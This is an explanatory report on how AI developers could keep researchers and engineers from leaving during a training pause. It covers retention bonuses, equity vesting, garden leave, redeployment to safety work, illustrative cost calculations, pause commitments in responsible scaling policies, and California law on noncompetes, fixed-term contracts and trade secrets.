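# Keeping AI researchers through a development pause with retention pay, deferred equity, garden leave and safety work

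## What a pause does to a developer's staff, and the tools for keeping them

An AI pause is a deliberate halt or delay in training or developing more capable AI models. A company that pauses still employs the researchers and engineers who know how to train these models, and they are free to resign. If some of them join a rival that has not paused, the rival speeds up and the pausing company may no longer be able to resume. Employers in other industries have long faced versions of this problem, and they usually respond with bonuses for staying, company shares earned over several years, paid leave for departing employees, and moves to other work inside the company.

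A full pause stops all capabilities research, the work meant to make AI models more able, and a partial pause stops some of it. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 was partial. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training (the training of its most advanced models) and shifted resources towards safety. The scope of a pause determines who loses their work. If a company halts its largest training runs but keeps its algorithm researchers working, fewer people have a reason to leave, though some progress continues too. A treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), points out that capabilities grow through both more computing power and better algorithms, so limiting one still allows progress through the other.

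Even during a strict pause, a company can offer its staff some technical work. The blog post *some thoughts on what would make me endorse an agi lab* suggests that a company could stop working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) and still build narrow systems for protein folding or self-driving cars, as well as better products from the technology it already has.

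The effect of a pause on staff also depends on which other companies have paused. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes developers who want to slow down, or say they do, but don't because the others would overtake them. A joint pause is the obvious remedy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised one with staff in September 2026, though agreement with competitors looked hard to reach, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) explains that a country that holds back alone is exposed to foreign progress, while two that pause together concede nothing to each other. The situation is similar for staff. When one company pauses alone, its researchers can do the same work at a competitor. When several pause together, those jobs disappear at all of them, and researchers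 who want to continue that work have to join a company outside the agreement or found a start-up.

### What leaves with a researcher

A researcher who resigns hands back the laptop and loses access to the code. What stays in their head is harder to list.

Some of it is know-how that nobody has written down, which the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge. Scientists now broadly accept that research depends on it, according to The New York Times (2026), and it is part of the reason laboratories so often fail to repeat each other's published results. Renee Wegrzyn, who later co-founded the company Transfyr, kept a notebook of her protein experiments that captured only a fraction of what she did, and her published results captured even less. The builders of one kind of laser could make it work but could not specify how, and other groups learned to build it through close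 contact and conversation. Hiring someone with such know-how gives a group about the closest contact possible. In AI, the equivalent might be a feel for whether a long training run is going wrong, based on signs that would mean little to an outsider.

Other knowledge is easy to state, and only secrecy protects it. Companies do not publish many of their training methods, and they publish even less about what failed. A failed experiment on a large model can use up a lot of computing time. A new colleague can spare the new employer that experiment by mentioning that the idea stopped working above a certain size, without passing on any documents. Leaks can also start before a hire. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI used internal Apple codenames to draw confidential information out of job candidates.

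Researchers who leave during a pause may take colleagues with them. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, an essay that disclaims any inside knowledge of how the companies run, argues that capabilities researchers can persuade others to follow because they tend to have the highest status in a lab and long track records there. It says a sudden pause would probably set off a backlash like the one at OpenAI, where employees threatened to leave together after the board dismissed Altman. Groups have left labs before, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. Axios reports that research also depends on trust and on teams that have worked together for a long time, so each departure also hurts the people who stay.

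How long this knowledge stays valuable depends on the kind of pause. If one company stops and the rest continue, its researchers' knowledge of the frontier goes out of date. In a joint pause the frontier does not move, so what they knew on the first day is still current years later. It may even become easier to use. *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that computing power keeps growing during a pause that everyone honours, so a secret effort reaches the frozen frontier sooner. A researcher who once needed a giant company to rebuild a leading model might, some years into the pause, need only a much smaller backer.

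### Four aims

"Keeping the researchers" can mean at least four things, and a company may achieve one and miss the others.

The simplest goal is to keep a person employed. This is easy to check, but it doesn't ensure that the person observes the pause. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* describes risks from employees who stay and break the pause from within, as well as from those who leave.

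A second aim is to keep staff from joining a rival. Someone who resigns to teach at a university or to test models for a government does not undermine it. This aim is probably the more important of the two for the public. The same essay argues that each additional lab to reach dangerous capabilities is another that might fail to stop, and a recruit from the paused company helps a rival get there faster.

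Keeping a former employee's knowledge out of use is even harder, because they can advise investors, publish, start a company or answer a friend's question without taking a job at a competitor.

Finally, the company may want a team that is ready to restart. Its researchers would need to stay together and in practice, and paying them not to work for two years would not achieve that. This aim also conflicts with keeping their knowledge out of use, since the natural way to stay in practice at capabilities research is to keep doing it.

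### Bonuses and equity

A retention bonus is money an employee receives on condition of staying until a set date. The company may pay it all on that date, in instalments along the way, or at the start with a clause requiring anyone who leaves early to repay it. It serves the first aim, employment, and keeps people from rivals only while they stay. Its weakness in a pause is that the company has to set the date without knowing how long the pause will last. After that date, the bonus gives employees no reason to stay.

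Equity, a stake in the company, works over a longer period. The employee receives a grant of shares or options at the start but earns it gradually, a process called vesting. The usual American schedule, according to the law firm Orrick (2026), runs for four years in 48 monthly steps with a one-year "cliff", which means that nothing vests for the first twelve months and then a quarter of the grant vests at once. With a grant of 4,800 shares, an employee who leaves after eleven months gets nothing, one who leaves after twelve gets 1,200 shares, and one who leaves after thirty gets 3,000 and gives up the other 1,800. The cliff is meant to ensure a new employee's commitment, but OpenAI dropped its own in December 2025. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) attributes the change to competition for research talent.

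Unvested shares give employees a reason to stay because they lose them by leaving. On a single grant, the number of unvested shares falls every month, so recent hires have the most to lose and veterans the least. This is a problem if the veterans are also the people whom others would follow out of the company. A rival can also cancel the loss with a make-whole payment, which replaces the unvested equity that a recruit gives up.

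A pay package at an AI company can contain several forms of equity, and some rules about when staff may sell it:

- A share option is the right to buy a share later at a price set on the day of the grant. In an example from a US non-profit's guide, NCEO's *Stock Options, Restricted Stock, Phantom Stock, Stock Appreciation Rights (SARs)*, an employee with options at $10 who uses them when the share stands at $25 gains $15 on each.
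- Restricted stock is shares that the employee cannot take possession of until they have worked for a certain time, often three to five years. With a restricted stock unit, the company hands over the shares only at that point.
- A refresh grant is a further grant to someone already on the staff, typically two or three years after the first, to keep them once the first has run out, as Carta's *47 Percent of Startup Employees Receive Refresh Equity Grants* explains.
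- A tender offer is an invitation to employees to sell vested shares, to the company or to investors. It matters most while the company is still private and the shares have no open market.
- A lock-up bars employees and other insiders from selling for a time after the company lists on a stock exchange, usually 180 days according to the US investor-education page *initial public offerings lockup agreements*.

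A lock-up does little to retain staff, because it only delays the sale of shares they already own and would keep if they resigned. If anything, tender offers and stock market listings make it easier to leave, because employees can turn vested shares into cash and depend less on their salaries. Anthropic's lock-up was also looser than most. When the company listed in November 2026, directors, staff and former staff other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), and about 1.3 billion more shares were due to become sellable in four stages by early February.

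Another drawback of equity is that a pause may reduce its value, which depends on expected profits, because a company that stops building better models may expect to earn less. Equity, like a bonus, is meant to keep people employed at the company, but it does this least well when the pause has cut the share price. *some thoughts on what would make me endorse an agi lab* proposes that the company warn new employees of this risk when they arrive. A reader's comment on *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* recommends paying people mainly in money that would keep its value through a pause, and another suggests that the labs buy back shares from their staff.

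### Garden leave

A noncompete is a contract term that stops a person from working for or starting a competitor for a time after they leave a job. About 5 million employees in Great Britain have one, typically lasting around six months, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025). Under a basic noncompete, the former employer pays the person nothing during that time.

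Garden leave is a waiting period before the job ends. An employee who has given notice stays on full salary until the notice runs out, but does no work and may not start another job. Northridge Law's *Proposals for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* recommends that British employers use long notice periods with garden leave to distance employees from the business before they can join a competitor. This serves the second aim, keeping the person from a rival, for a fixed number of months. It also partly serves the third, because in a fast-moving field the person's knowledge becomes dated while they wait. It doesn't help with a restart, since the person is leaving anyway.

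*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* proposes paid time off, for several years if necessary, for employees who are unhappy about the pause. Unlike garden leave, it is for people who have not resigned. They would remain on the staff and could come back when work resumed.

### Redeployment

Redeployment moves people from capabilities research to other work in the same company. In a pause, the natural choice is safety work, which includes alignment (getting models to act as their developers intend), security, monitoring, and evaluation of what models can do. Of the four tools, redeployment comes closest to keeping a team ready to restart, because people stay together and keep working with advanced models. It also keeps them employed and away from rivals, if they like the new work enough to stay.

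Of these tools, safety work does the least to keep researchers' knowledge out of use. It draws on much the same skills as capabilities research, and some of its results make models more capable, as a reader discussing *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* observes.

People in that discussion also disagree about whether a company could do it quickly. One side doubts that a large company can switch much of its workforce to new tasks within days or weeks, and suggests giving every employee a "pause role" in advance, a project to join if a pause came. It concedes that the right projects would depend on what had caused the pause. The other side answers that software companies reorganise all the time and that most jobs would hardly change. It argues that people who keep servers running or clean data can do so whatever the purpose, which leaves a fairly small number of researchers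 to place, and that the good ones probably have safety projects in mind already. Neither side offers data, but the second side's argument narrows the problem to the few people whose work would change most, who are also the people a rival would most like to hire.

### Why noncompetes are missing from the list

Where the law allows it, an employer could add a noncompete to these tools and rely less on the others. The Department for Business and Trade expects that if Britain banned noncompetes, employers might turn to higher pay, bonuses and garden leave, take deferred pay away from people who join a competitor, and share information less widely inside the company. Most of the leading American AI developers are in California, where noncompetes are already void. Anthropic gives a San Francisco address in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), OpenAI is in the same city, and Google and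 Meta have their headquarters a short drive to the south. These developers can pay a researcher to stay away from a rival but cannot rely on a noncompete to enforce it.

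## The incentives of researchers and the price of making them stay

A company that expects its best researchers to resign if it pauses has a good reason not to pause. This is the central point of *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, an essay on conditional pauses, in which a developer decides in advance to stop if its models show certain dangerous abilities. Managers who fear mass resignations will be reluctant to conclude that their models have those abilities. If they pause anyway and lose staff each time, capabilities researchers will gather at the developers least willing to stop.

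The essay offers reasoning but no data, and it assumes that the leading labs have basically no plans for a pause. Fear of departures evidently doesn't prevent every pause, since OpenAI held a partial one in August 2026. But a company worried about losing staff may well choose a shorter or narrower pause than it otherwise would. Outsiders cannot see pauses that companies considered and dropped.

### Cheap remedies and expensive ones

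Several of the remedies in *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* cost little. A company could run an internal prediction market, in which staff bet on whether a pause will begin by a certain date, and warn everyone if a pause looks likely within the next year. It could keep a restructuring plan up to date, so that a pause leaves fewer people without a role. It could also praise small personal sacrifices for safety and agree with other developers to pause together. Paid time off for unhappy staff, possibly for years, would be expensive.

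Early notice gives staff a year to look for another job and rivals a year to try to recruit them, a drawback that *some thoughts on what would make me endorse an agi lab* doesn't discuss. At a publicly traded company, the prediction market's odds could also move the share price, so lawyers might object to showing them to the whole staff. The essay also proposes warning people when they join. Anyone who takes the job has then accepted the risk, though some good candidates will presumably go elsewhere.

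Readers of the forum essay added cash pay, share buybacks and a "pause role" for every employee. One thinks that a company that already devotes tens of per cent of its people and resources to safety could move the rest of its staff into that work fairly easily, but that a company with a tiny safety effort probably could not. Another expects governments to nationalise the labs and forbid researchers to emigrate or work for anyone else. This would keep researchers from joining rivals, but the same reader doubts that such a government would pause development at all.

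### The choice to stay or leave

A simple inequality shows what each remedy can change. Measure everything in money over the length of the pause. A researcher stays if

*S* + *V* + *B* + *W* ≥ *R* + *M*

- *S* is salary at the pausing company.
- *V* is the value of the equity that vests during the pause.
- *B* is the retention bonus.
- *W* is how much pay the researcher would give up to do the work on offer here instead of the work at the rival. It is negative for someone who would rather be at the rival.
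- *R* is the rival's salary and new shares over the same period.
- *M* is the part of the rival's make-whole payment that arrives in that period.

If the rival replaces all the unvested equity on its original schedule, *M* equals *V* and the two cancel. The unvested shares then only make the hire more expensive for the rival, which may be enough to deter it.

A pause lowers *V* if the share price falls, and it lowers *W* for people who joined to build the most capable models. For others, it may raise *W*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that many of its recruits joined because of a responsible practice the company was known for (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He has an interest in believing this, and choosing an employer for its caution is easier than giving up one's research for it. Still, a pause should cost a company less if it has hired such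 people for years than if it has attracted researchers mainly with pay.

*W* also depends on who else stays, so departures can come in clusters. A small bonus paid early might therefore prevent losses that a much larger one could not reverse later.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher holds a $12 million equity grant that vests evenly over 48 months, or $250,000 a month. After 18 months, $7.5 million is still unvested. The company then announces a 12-month pause, and its share price falls by 40%.

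Because of the pause, the shares that vest over the next year will be worth $1.8 million to the researcher instead of $3 million. The whole unvested stake is now worth $4.5 million, so a rival can replace it for $3 million less than before.

The company must add $1.2 million for the year to restore the old rate of pay. If 400 people hold similar grants, the total cost is $480 million. This covers only the fall in the share price. The company might need to pay more if the work has become less attractive or a rival has improved its offer.

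Suppose a rival pays the same salary plus $5 million a year in shares and cash, including that year's make-whole instalments. Before the pause, a researcher who stayed received $3 million a year in vested shares, so anyone who turned down that offer must have valued the work at the old company at $2 million a year or more. During the pause, a researcher who stays receives $1.8 million. One who still values the work at $2 million needs a bonus of $1.2 million, as before. One who now likes the two jobs equally, pay aside, needs $3.2 million, or $1.28 billion for 400 people.

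In a joint pause, the rival's shares also fall, and the rival has less reason to hire. If its offer drops by the same 40%, to $3 million, a researcher with no preference between the jobs needs $1.2 million to stay, while one who still values the old company's work at $2 million needs no extra pay.

| Situation | Extra value placed on the work at the old company | Bonus per person | Bonus for 400 people |
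|---|---|---|---|
| Rival offers $5 million, one company pauses | $2 million | $1.2 million | $480 million |
| Rival offers $5 million, one company pauses | none | $3.2 million | $1.28 billion |
| Rival offers $3 million, joint pause | $2 million | none | none |
| Rival offers $3 million, joint pause | none | $1.2 million | $480 million |

In this example, losing interest in the work adds $2 million to the bonus a researcher needs, more than the fall in the share price does. A company can therefore save money by finding its researchers good projects. Each $100,000 a year that a researcher would give up for those projects cuts the bill for 400 people by $40 million. A joint pause also saves $2 million per researcher, even if no one enjoys safety work more. But if one well-funded developer stays outside the agreement and still offers $5 million, companies will again need to pay the higher bonuses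 to keep anyone it wants to hire.

Share options would do worse than the shares in this example, because exercising an option to buy at the old price would gain nothing until the share price recovers.

### What each kind of bonus rewards

Equity gives researchers a financial incentive to end the pause. If the researcher in the example has kept every vested share, the full grant is worth $7.2 million during the pause, and the researcher gains $4.8 million if the share price recovers when training resumes. A cash bonus of $1.2 million does not remove that incentive, and some of the researchers who have it may also advise on whether the next model is safe to train.

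Share buybacks can remove part of it. Buying the vested shares at the old price would cost the company $4.5 million a person, or $1.8 billion for 400 people. Buying them at the new price would cost $1.08 billion but make the staff's loss permanent, which they may resent. Neither buyback would give anyone a reason to stay.

The company might use its cash better by replacing the unvested shares. It could promise $250,000 a month for the remaining 30 months in place of stock now worth $150,000 a month. This would cost an extra $100,000 a month, the same as matching the old rate with a bonus. But a rival would again have to replace $7.5 million instead of $4.5 million, and the researcher would no longer gain if those shares recovered. The drawbacks are that the company would have to pay 400 people $1.2 billion a year in cash, when investors may be reluctant to provide it, and that the staff would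 miss any large rise in the shares after the pause.

A retention bonus paid on a fixed date doesn't depend on when the pause ends, so it doesn't influence safety decisions. But if the pause runs past that date, the bonus no longer gives researchers a reason to stay, and if the pause ends early, the company is still paying them to stay when it may no longer need to.

A bonus due at the end of the pause solves the problem of not knowing how long the pause will last, but it creates a worse one, because someone who would collect $1.2 million on the day training resumes has a reason to find that the model is ready. Contracts would also need to specify whether the pause ends when a company restarts small experiments or only when it begins its next large training run.

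One compromise is a bonus of $100,000 for each month of the pause, paid a year after that month's work, whether or not the pause is over. Employees then get no lump sum if the pause ends early. Anyone who leaves after the scheme's first year gives up about $1.2 million in unpaid bonuses. The scheme gives employees little reason to stay in the first months, when little money has built up. Those months matter most in a solo pause, because a leaver's knowledge is still fresh. An upfront payment, with a repayment clause where the law allows one, could help keep people during that period.

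Paying all 400 people is simple, but much of the money goes to people who would have stayed anyway. If 100 of them would otherwise have left, $480 million is $4.8 million for each departure prevented. Paying $3.2 million to only the 40 most sought-after researchers would cost $128 million. Targeting them fits the forum essay's claim that a few senior capabilities researchers can take others with them when they leave.

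Selective payments reward people for having worked on what the company now considers too dangerous to continue, while the safety researchers who have to make it safe get nothing extra. If the company uses outside offers to decide who gets a bonus, everyone has a reason to seek an offer. A list of the 40 people a company most needs to keep is also useful to recruiters, so it would have to stay secret in an industry where colleagues talk about pay. A modest bonus for everyone affected, with larger deferred payments for people whose knowledge would help a rival most, probably reduces these problems, though it won't remove the resentment.

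### Fourteen days or many years

The cost of retention depends heavily on how long the pause lasts, and the proposals of late 2026 differ enormously in length. Amodei has committed Anthropic to try a 14-day waiting period and proposes a legal one of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, says in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown.

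A waiting period is milder than a pause because researchers can keep working with the models they already had, although the company is not allowed to use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Most researchers would keep their projects, and a 40% fall in the share price would be surprising. At the invented example's rate of $100,000 per person a month, paying 400 people would cost about $18 million for 14 days and between $79 million and $118 million for 60 to 90 days, figures best read as upper limits.

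The halts that are easiest on staff also seem to change the timetable least. Lifland reports median estimates from a model, all of them uncertain. A 14-day wait for every new AI model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a 60-to-90-day wait would delay it by about two months. The longer wait would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's decision to put off its next pretraining run, the long first stage of training a model, by at least six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues. Lifland thinks this last estimate is slightly too low.

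If the pause in the example lasted several years, the annual cost would rise after 30 months, when the old grant has fully vested. The company would then have to pay each researcher the whole $3 million a year, not just the missing $1.2 million. The total over five years would be $10.5 million a person, or $4.2 billion for 400 people. The company would have spent some of this on refresh grants anyway, but now it would have no new models to sell. Over five years, some researchers will also want to do research again whatever the pay, and others will have earned enough to stop working.

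A solo pause of that length makes little sense for other reasons. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Rivals would pass the paused company within a year or so, and then have much less to learn from its staff. Retention pay for a solo pause should therefore be highest at the start.

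Lifland accepts that the United States does not have a lead of many years over China and thinks a long slowdown probably needs an international deal. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research first, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. Amodei rejects a stop or pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, retention would cost a company most during the negotiations, when its staff could still take jobs elsewhere, and less if the negotiations succeeded. The company could offer generous bonuses for the months of talks and renegotiate pay once it knew whether competitors were stopping too.

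### Newcomers and automated research

Retention pay is wasted if rivals can do without the researchers it keeps. A commenter on *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that AI researchers are scarce only because fewer than a few thousand people have ever had access to large computing clusters. In the commenter's view, if these researchers are paid not to work on capabilities, high salaries will attract tens of thousands of newcomers who will learn the same skills. The commenter also calls it defeatist for a company to give up its lead and spend its savings on keeping people idle.

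This argument is persuasive for a long pause by one company, because its rivals have clusters on which newcomers can learn. It is much weaker for a pause of 60 or 90 days, which would be over before a newcomer had learned much. In a joint pause, newcomers would have trouble getting the experience because few developers would be running large experiments. Newcomers also learn fastest from people who already know the work. When researchers stay with the paused company, rivals have fewer people to teach their recruits, so retention can slow the arrival of replacements even if it cannot prevent it.

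The same commenter raises a harder problem, that AI will let companies replace scarce researchers with computing power. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets a threshold for this. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automated research is a plausible main reason. Doubling means two years' worth of progress in one. If a normal year's progress were equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, the doubled rate would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase.

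Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on its observations of current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements can both be true, since one is about where the research is going and the other is about a single model. Together they suggest that human researchers still mattered in late 2026 and that Anthropic expected this to change soon.

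Partial automation may make some departures more damaging. If AI agents can write the code and run the experiments, a rival needs fewer people, but it still gains from someone who knows which experiments are worth running, because that person could redirect a great deal of automated work. This is a reason to spend retention money mainly on researchers with unusual judgement or secret knowledge, and less on people whose work the models can already do. Once models can replace the whole research staff at a similar cost, keeping researchers will hardly slow a rival that has such a model. Preventing theft of the paused company's own models would then matter more.

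### What Anthropic's safety policies have promised

The forum essay assumed that companies had no plans for their staff in a pause. A commenter who referred to Anthropic as "we" replied that the company had discussed what it would do, and that a pause would probably be stressful for reasons that began before the pause.

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. It also promised to "manage our plans and finances" to support a pause, and to document and test its procedures for stopping a training run. During a pause, it would work on security and anything else needed to resume safely, while its partners kept access to existing models. A developer with money in reserve can afford retention bonuses, and security work would occupy at least some researchers. But the pause clause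 did not mention bonuses, new roles or employees' equity.

Readers disagreed about how firm the commitment was. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the first policy as a commitment to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* argues that the policy did not strictly require a pause and that Anthropic had presented it misleadingly. The policy's text supports some of that doubt, because it allowed Anthropic to loosen the commitment substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe.

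By May 2025 the promises dealt with staff a little more directly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to pause a training run if the new model matched one that needed stronger security and that security was not yet in place. The company also promised to "set expectations with internal stakeholders about the potential for such pauses", which resembles the forum essay's early notice, and to write procedures for pausing and test them in exercises. A company could learn from such an exercise which teams would have no work during a pause, if the exercise covered people as well as computers.

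Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the promise to meet its safety standards whatever its competitors did. In the version that took effect in July, Anthropic explains that if one developer stops while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) had said in a note on an April revision that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but the July version contains no clause on staff or finances for a pause.

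Anthropic also kept a conditional commitment to delay. If it has built, or is about to build, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will hold back development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Researchers who leave for a competitor during the delay help close that lead, so enough departures could end the commitment before the safety work is finished.

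## What the law says about where a departing researcher may work

A former employer's power to restrict a departing researcher's next job depends mainly on where the researcher works. Employers in California have almost no such power. In London, they can often keep a researcher from joining a rival for several months, and a 2025 Florida statute allows up to four years.

### California's ban

Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids any contract to the extent that it stops someone from "engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business of any kind" (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 16600*). The legal software vendor Vaquill AI found the same rule on the legislature's website on 6 October 2026.

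In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the California Supreme Court held that the ban covers even narrow restrictions, which some federal courts had thought it allowed. Raymond Edwards, a tax manager, had promised the accounting firm that for 18 months after leaving he would not do similar work for clients he had recently served there. The court voided this restriction even though he was free to join any competitor. GMSR, the law firm that represented Edwards, explains in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP (2008) 44 Cal.4th 937* that a noncompete is void if it restrains an employee in any way from working for another employer.

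According to Crowell & Moring's *California Supreme Court Leaves Intact Broad Prohibitions On Enforceability Of Non-compete Agreements* (2008), the remaining exceptions to California's ban on noncompetes concern the sale or dissolution of a business. Since AI researchers often own shares, a company might try to obtain a noncompete by buying those shares back. In *Bosley Medical Group v. Abramson* (1984), an employer required a doctor to buy stock and sell it back on leaving. The Court of Appeal called this a sham and refused to enforce the noncompete. A noncompete tied to a share buyback during a pause would probably fail too if the buyback's real purpose was to restrain the seller.

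Until 2024 an employer risked little by putting a void clause in a contract, and an employee who didn't know it was void might obey it. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16600.1* now makes including such a clause unlawful in itself. Employers also had until 14 February 2024 to write individually to affected staff, including anyone employed after 1 January 2022 who had since left, to say that their noncompetes were void. A breach counts as unfair competition, which carries a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, according to Vaquill AI.

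The other addition, section 16600.5, makes a void noncompete unenforceable wherever and whenever the parties signed it. An employer that tries to enforce one commits a civil violation, even if the person worked outside California (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5*). The legislature reasoned that California has a strong interest in protecting anyone a California employer wants to hire, whatever state they live in (LegiScan, *Bill Text*).

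But judges in other states don't have to follow California's ban on noncompete agreements. In *DraftKings v. Hermalyn* (2024), an executive left a Massachusetts betting company for a competitor's California business. A federal court applied Massachusetts law, as the contract specified, and barred him from competing anywhere in the United States for a year. The appeals court upheld the order and declined to exempt California.

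People who already live and work in California have better protection, because section 925 of the Labor Code generally lets them refuse to have their disputes heard in another state. The main exception, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), covers employees whose own lawyer helped negotiate the contract, and the most sought-after AI researchers may well have had such help. Section 16600.5 now forbids their employers to use this exception to enforce a noncompete, though a court in another state might disagree.

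### Garden leave in California

Garden leave avoids section 16600 while the researcher is still an employee. In *Techno Lite v. Emcod* (2020), employees argued that section 16600 voided their promise not to compete with their employer while they worked there. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument, explaining that the section "does not affect limitations on an employee's conduct or duties while employed" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Employers May Prohibit California Employees From Competing During Employment*, 2020). A company can therefore take a researcher off all projects, close their accounts, keep them out of the office and forbid them to help another lab, as long as it keeps paying them.

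In California, as in most of the United States, an employee without a fixed term can normally resign with immediate effect. A contract may require 60 days' notice, but *Garden Leave Provisions in Employment Agreements* (Steinmeyer and Rasnick, 2024) explains that courts are reluctant to enforce such clauses directly, because this would mean ordering people to stay in a job against their will.

In the Oregon case *Aitkin v. USI*, an insurance broker whose contract called for 60 days' garden leave resigned with immediate effect and joined a competitor. The judge first issued a temporary order keeping him from the new job for the 60 days, since he was being paid and the burden was small. The court later held that he had broken his contract, but that his employment had ended on the day he chose, and his duty of loyalty had ended with it. Because Oregon enforces some noncompetes and California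 enforces almost none, a researcher in California should find it easier than he did to move to a competitor.

An employer could also seek damages from a researcher who leaves without notice. In 2008 a federal court in Massachusetts refused to hold a Bear Stearns broker to 90 days' garden leave, but thought the bank was likely to win a claim for breach of contract. Seeking damages would be risky in California. If leaving without notice costs a researcher a large sum, the notice clause starts to work like a noncompete, and an employer that tries to enforce a noncompete there is breaking the law.

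No California appellate court appears to have decided how long a notice period can be before it becomes a restraint. The closest guidance is *Golden v. California Emergency Physicians* (2018), a federal appeal about a settlement that would have limited where a doctor could work. According to the law firm AALRR, the test is whether a term "significantly or materially" impedes someone's profession. A commentary on JD Supra suggests that *Golden* also casts doubt on repayment clauses and other terms meant to discourage early departures. Two weeks' notice would surely pass the test, but six months probably would not, at least against someone who has already left, because a researcher's knowledge can lose much of its value in that time.

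A company in California can offer garden leave, but a researcher can end it at any time. The company can't enforce a researcher's promise not to join a rival after leaving, because section 16600 has no exception for paid noncompetes.

### Fixed-term contracts

California law gives employers one way to hold an employee who wants to leave, best known from the entertainment business. Section 3423 of the Civil Code lets a court issue an injunction, an order forbidding some act, against a person who breaks a written contract for services of a "special, unique, unusual, extraordinary, or intellectual character". The loss must be one that money cannot adequately compensate for, and the contract must meet minimum pay rules, which start at $12,000 for the first year, a trivial sum for an AI company.

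The injunction stops people from working for someone else until the contract ends, which is what a pausing company wants, but it doesn't force them to work. Section 2855 of the Labor Code limits enforcement to seven years from the start of service. Warner Bros. had suspended the actress Olivia de Havilland and added the missed time to her contract, but the Court of Appeal held in 1944 that the limit was seven calendar years, including time under suspension.

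Section 16600 probably wouldn't void a fixed-term employment contract, since the contract restricts the researcher only during its term. When Netflix hired executives who were under fixed-term contracts at Fox, Fox won an injunction against further poaching. The Court of Appeal acknowledged the policy behind section 16600 but gave more weight to stable, predictable fixed-term employment, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023). The injunction restrained Netflix, so a researcher's fixed-term contract could deter a rival from hiring them even if no one sues the researcher.

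The services of a researcher who designed a lab's main training method could fairly be called "unique" and "intellectual", but those of one engineer among hundreds could not, so the company would have to make its case person by person. No reported decision seems to have addressed this question for an AI researcher.

A three-year contract also binds the employer, which generally cannot dismiss the researcher early without a good reason and so might owe full pay long after the pause. Most existing staff don't have such contracts. The company would need to persuade them to sign, presumably with a large bonus, and the people already thinking of leaving would be the least willing. Still, signing a few dozen senior people to three-year contracts before a pause begins looks realistic, and the contracts would be more useful than any notice clause if a court upheld them.

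### Trade secrets

Without an enforceable contract, a California employer has to rely on trade secret law. California protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, as long as its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. This can include the results of failed experiments, but it doesn't include a researcher's general skill, such as a feel for when a training run is going wrong.

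A company can sue over trade secrets that someone has taken, used or threatened to use. In some states it can also argue "inevitable disclosure", the theory that a person who knows the secrets and takes a similar job at a direct competitor is bound to reveal them. A court that accepts this theory can block the job without proof that the person took anything or intends to.

In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), California's Court of Appeal rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine, under which a court can bar someone from a new job because they would inevitably use their former employer's trade secrets there. Whyte, a senior salesman at the lockmaker Schlage, accepted a job with one of its main competitors but still attended important meetings at Schlage, according to WilmerHale's *Narrowing of Trade Secret Protection under California Law*. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but no noncompete.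 The court held that the doctrine would give Schlage an after-the-fact noncompete that Whyte had never agreed to. The legal publisher FindLaw describes the judgment as the first published California decision to reject the doctrine. Under the federal trade secrets statute of 2016, a judge likewise cannot restrict someone's new job merely because of what they know.

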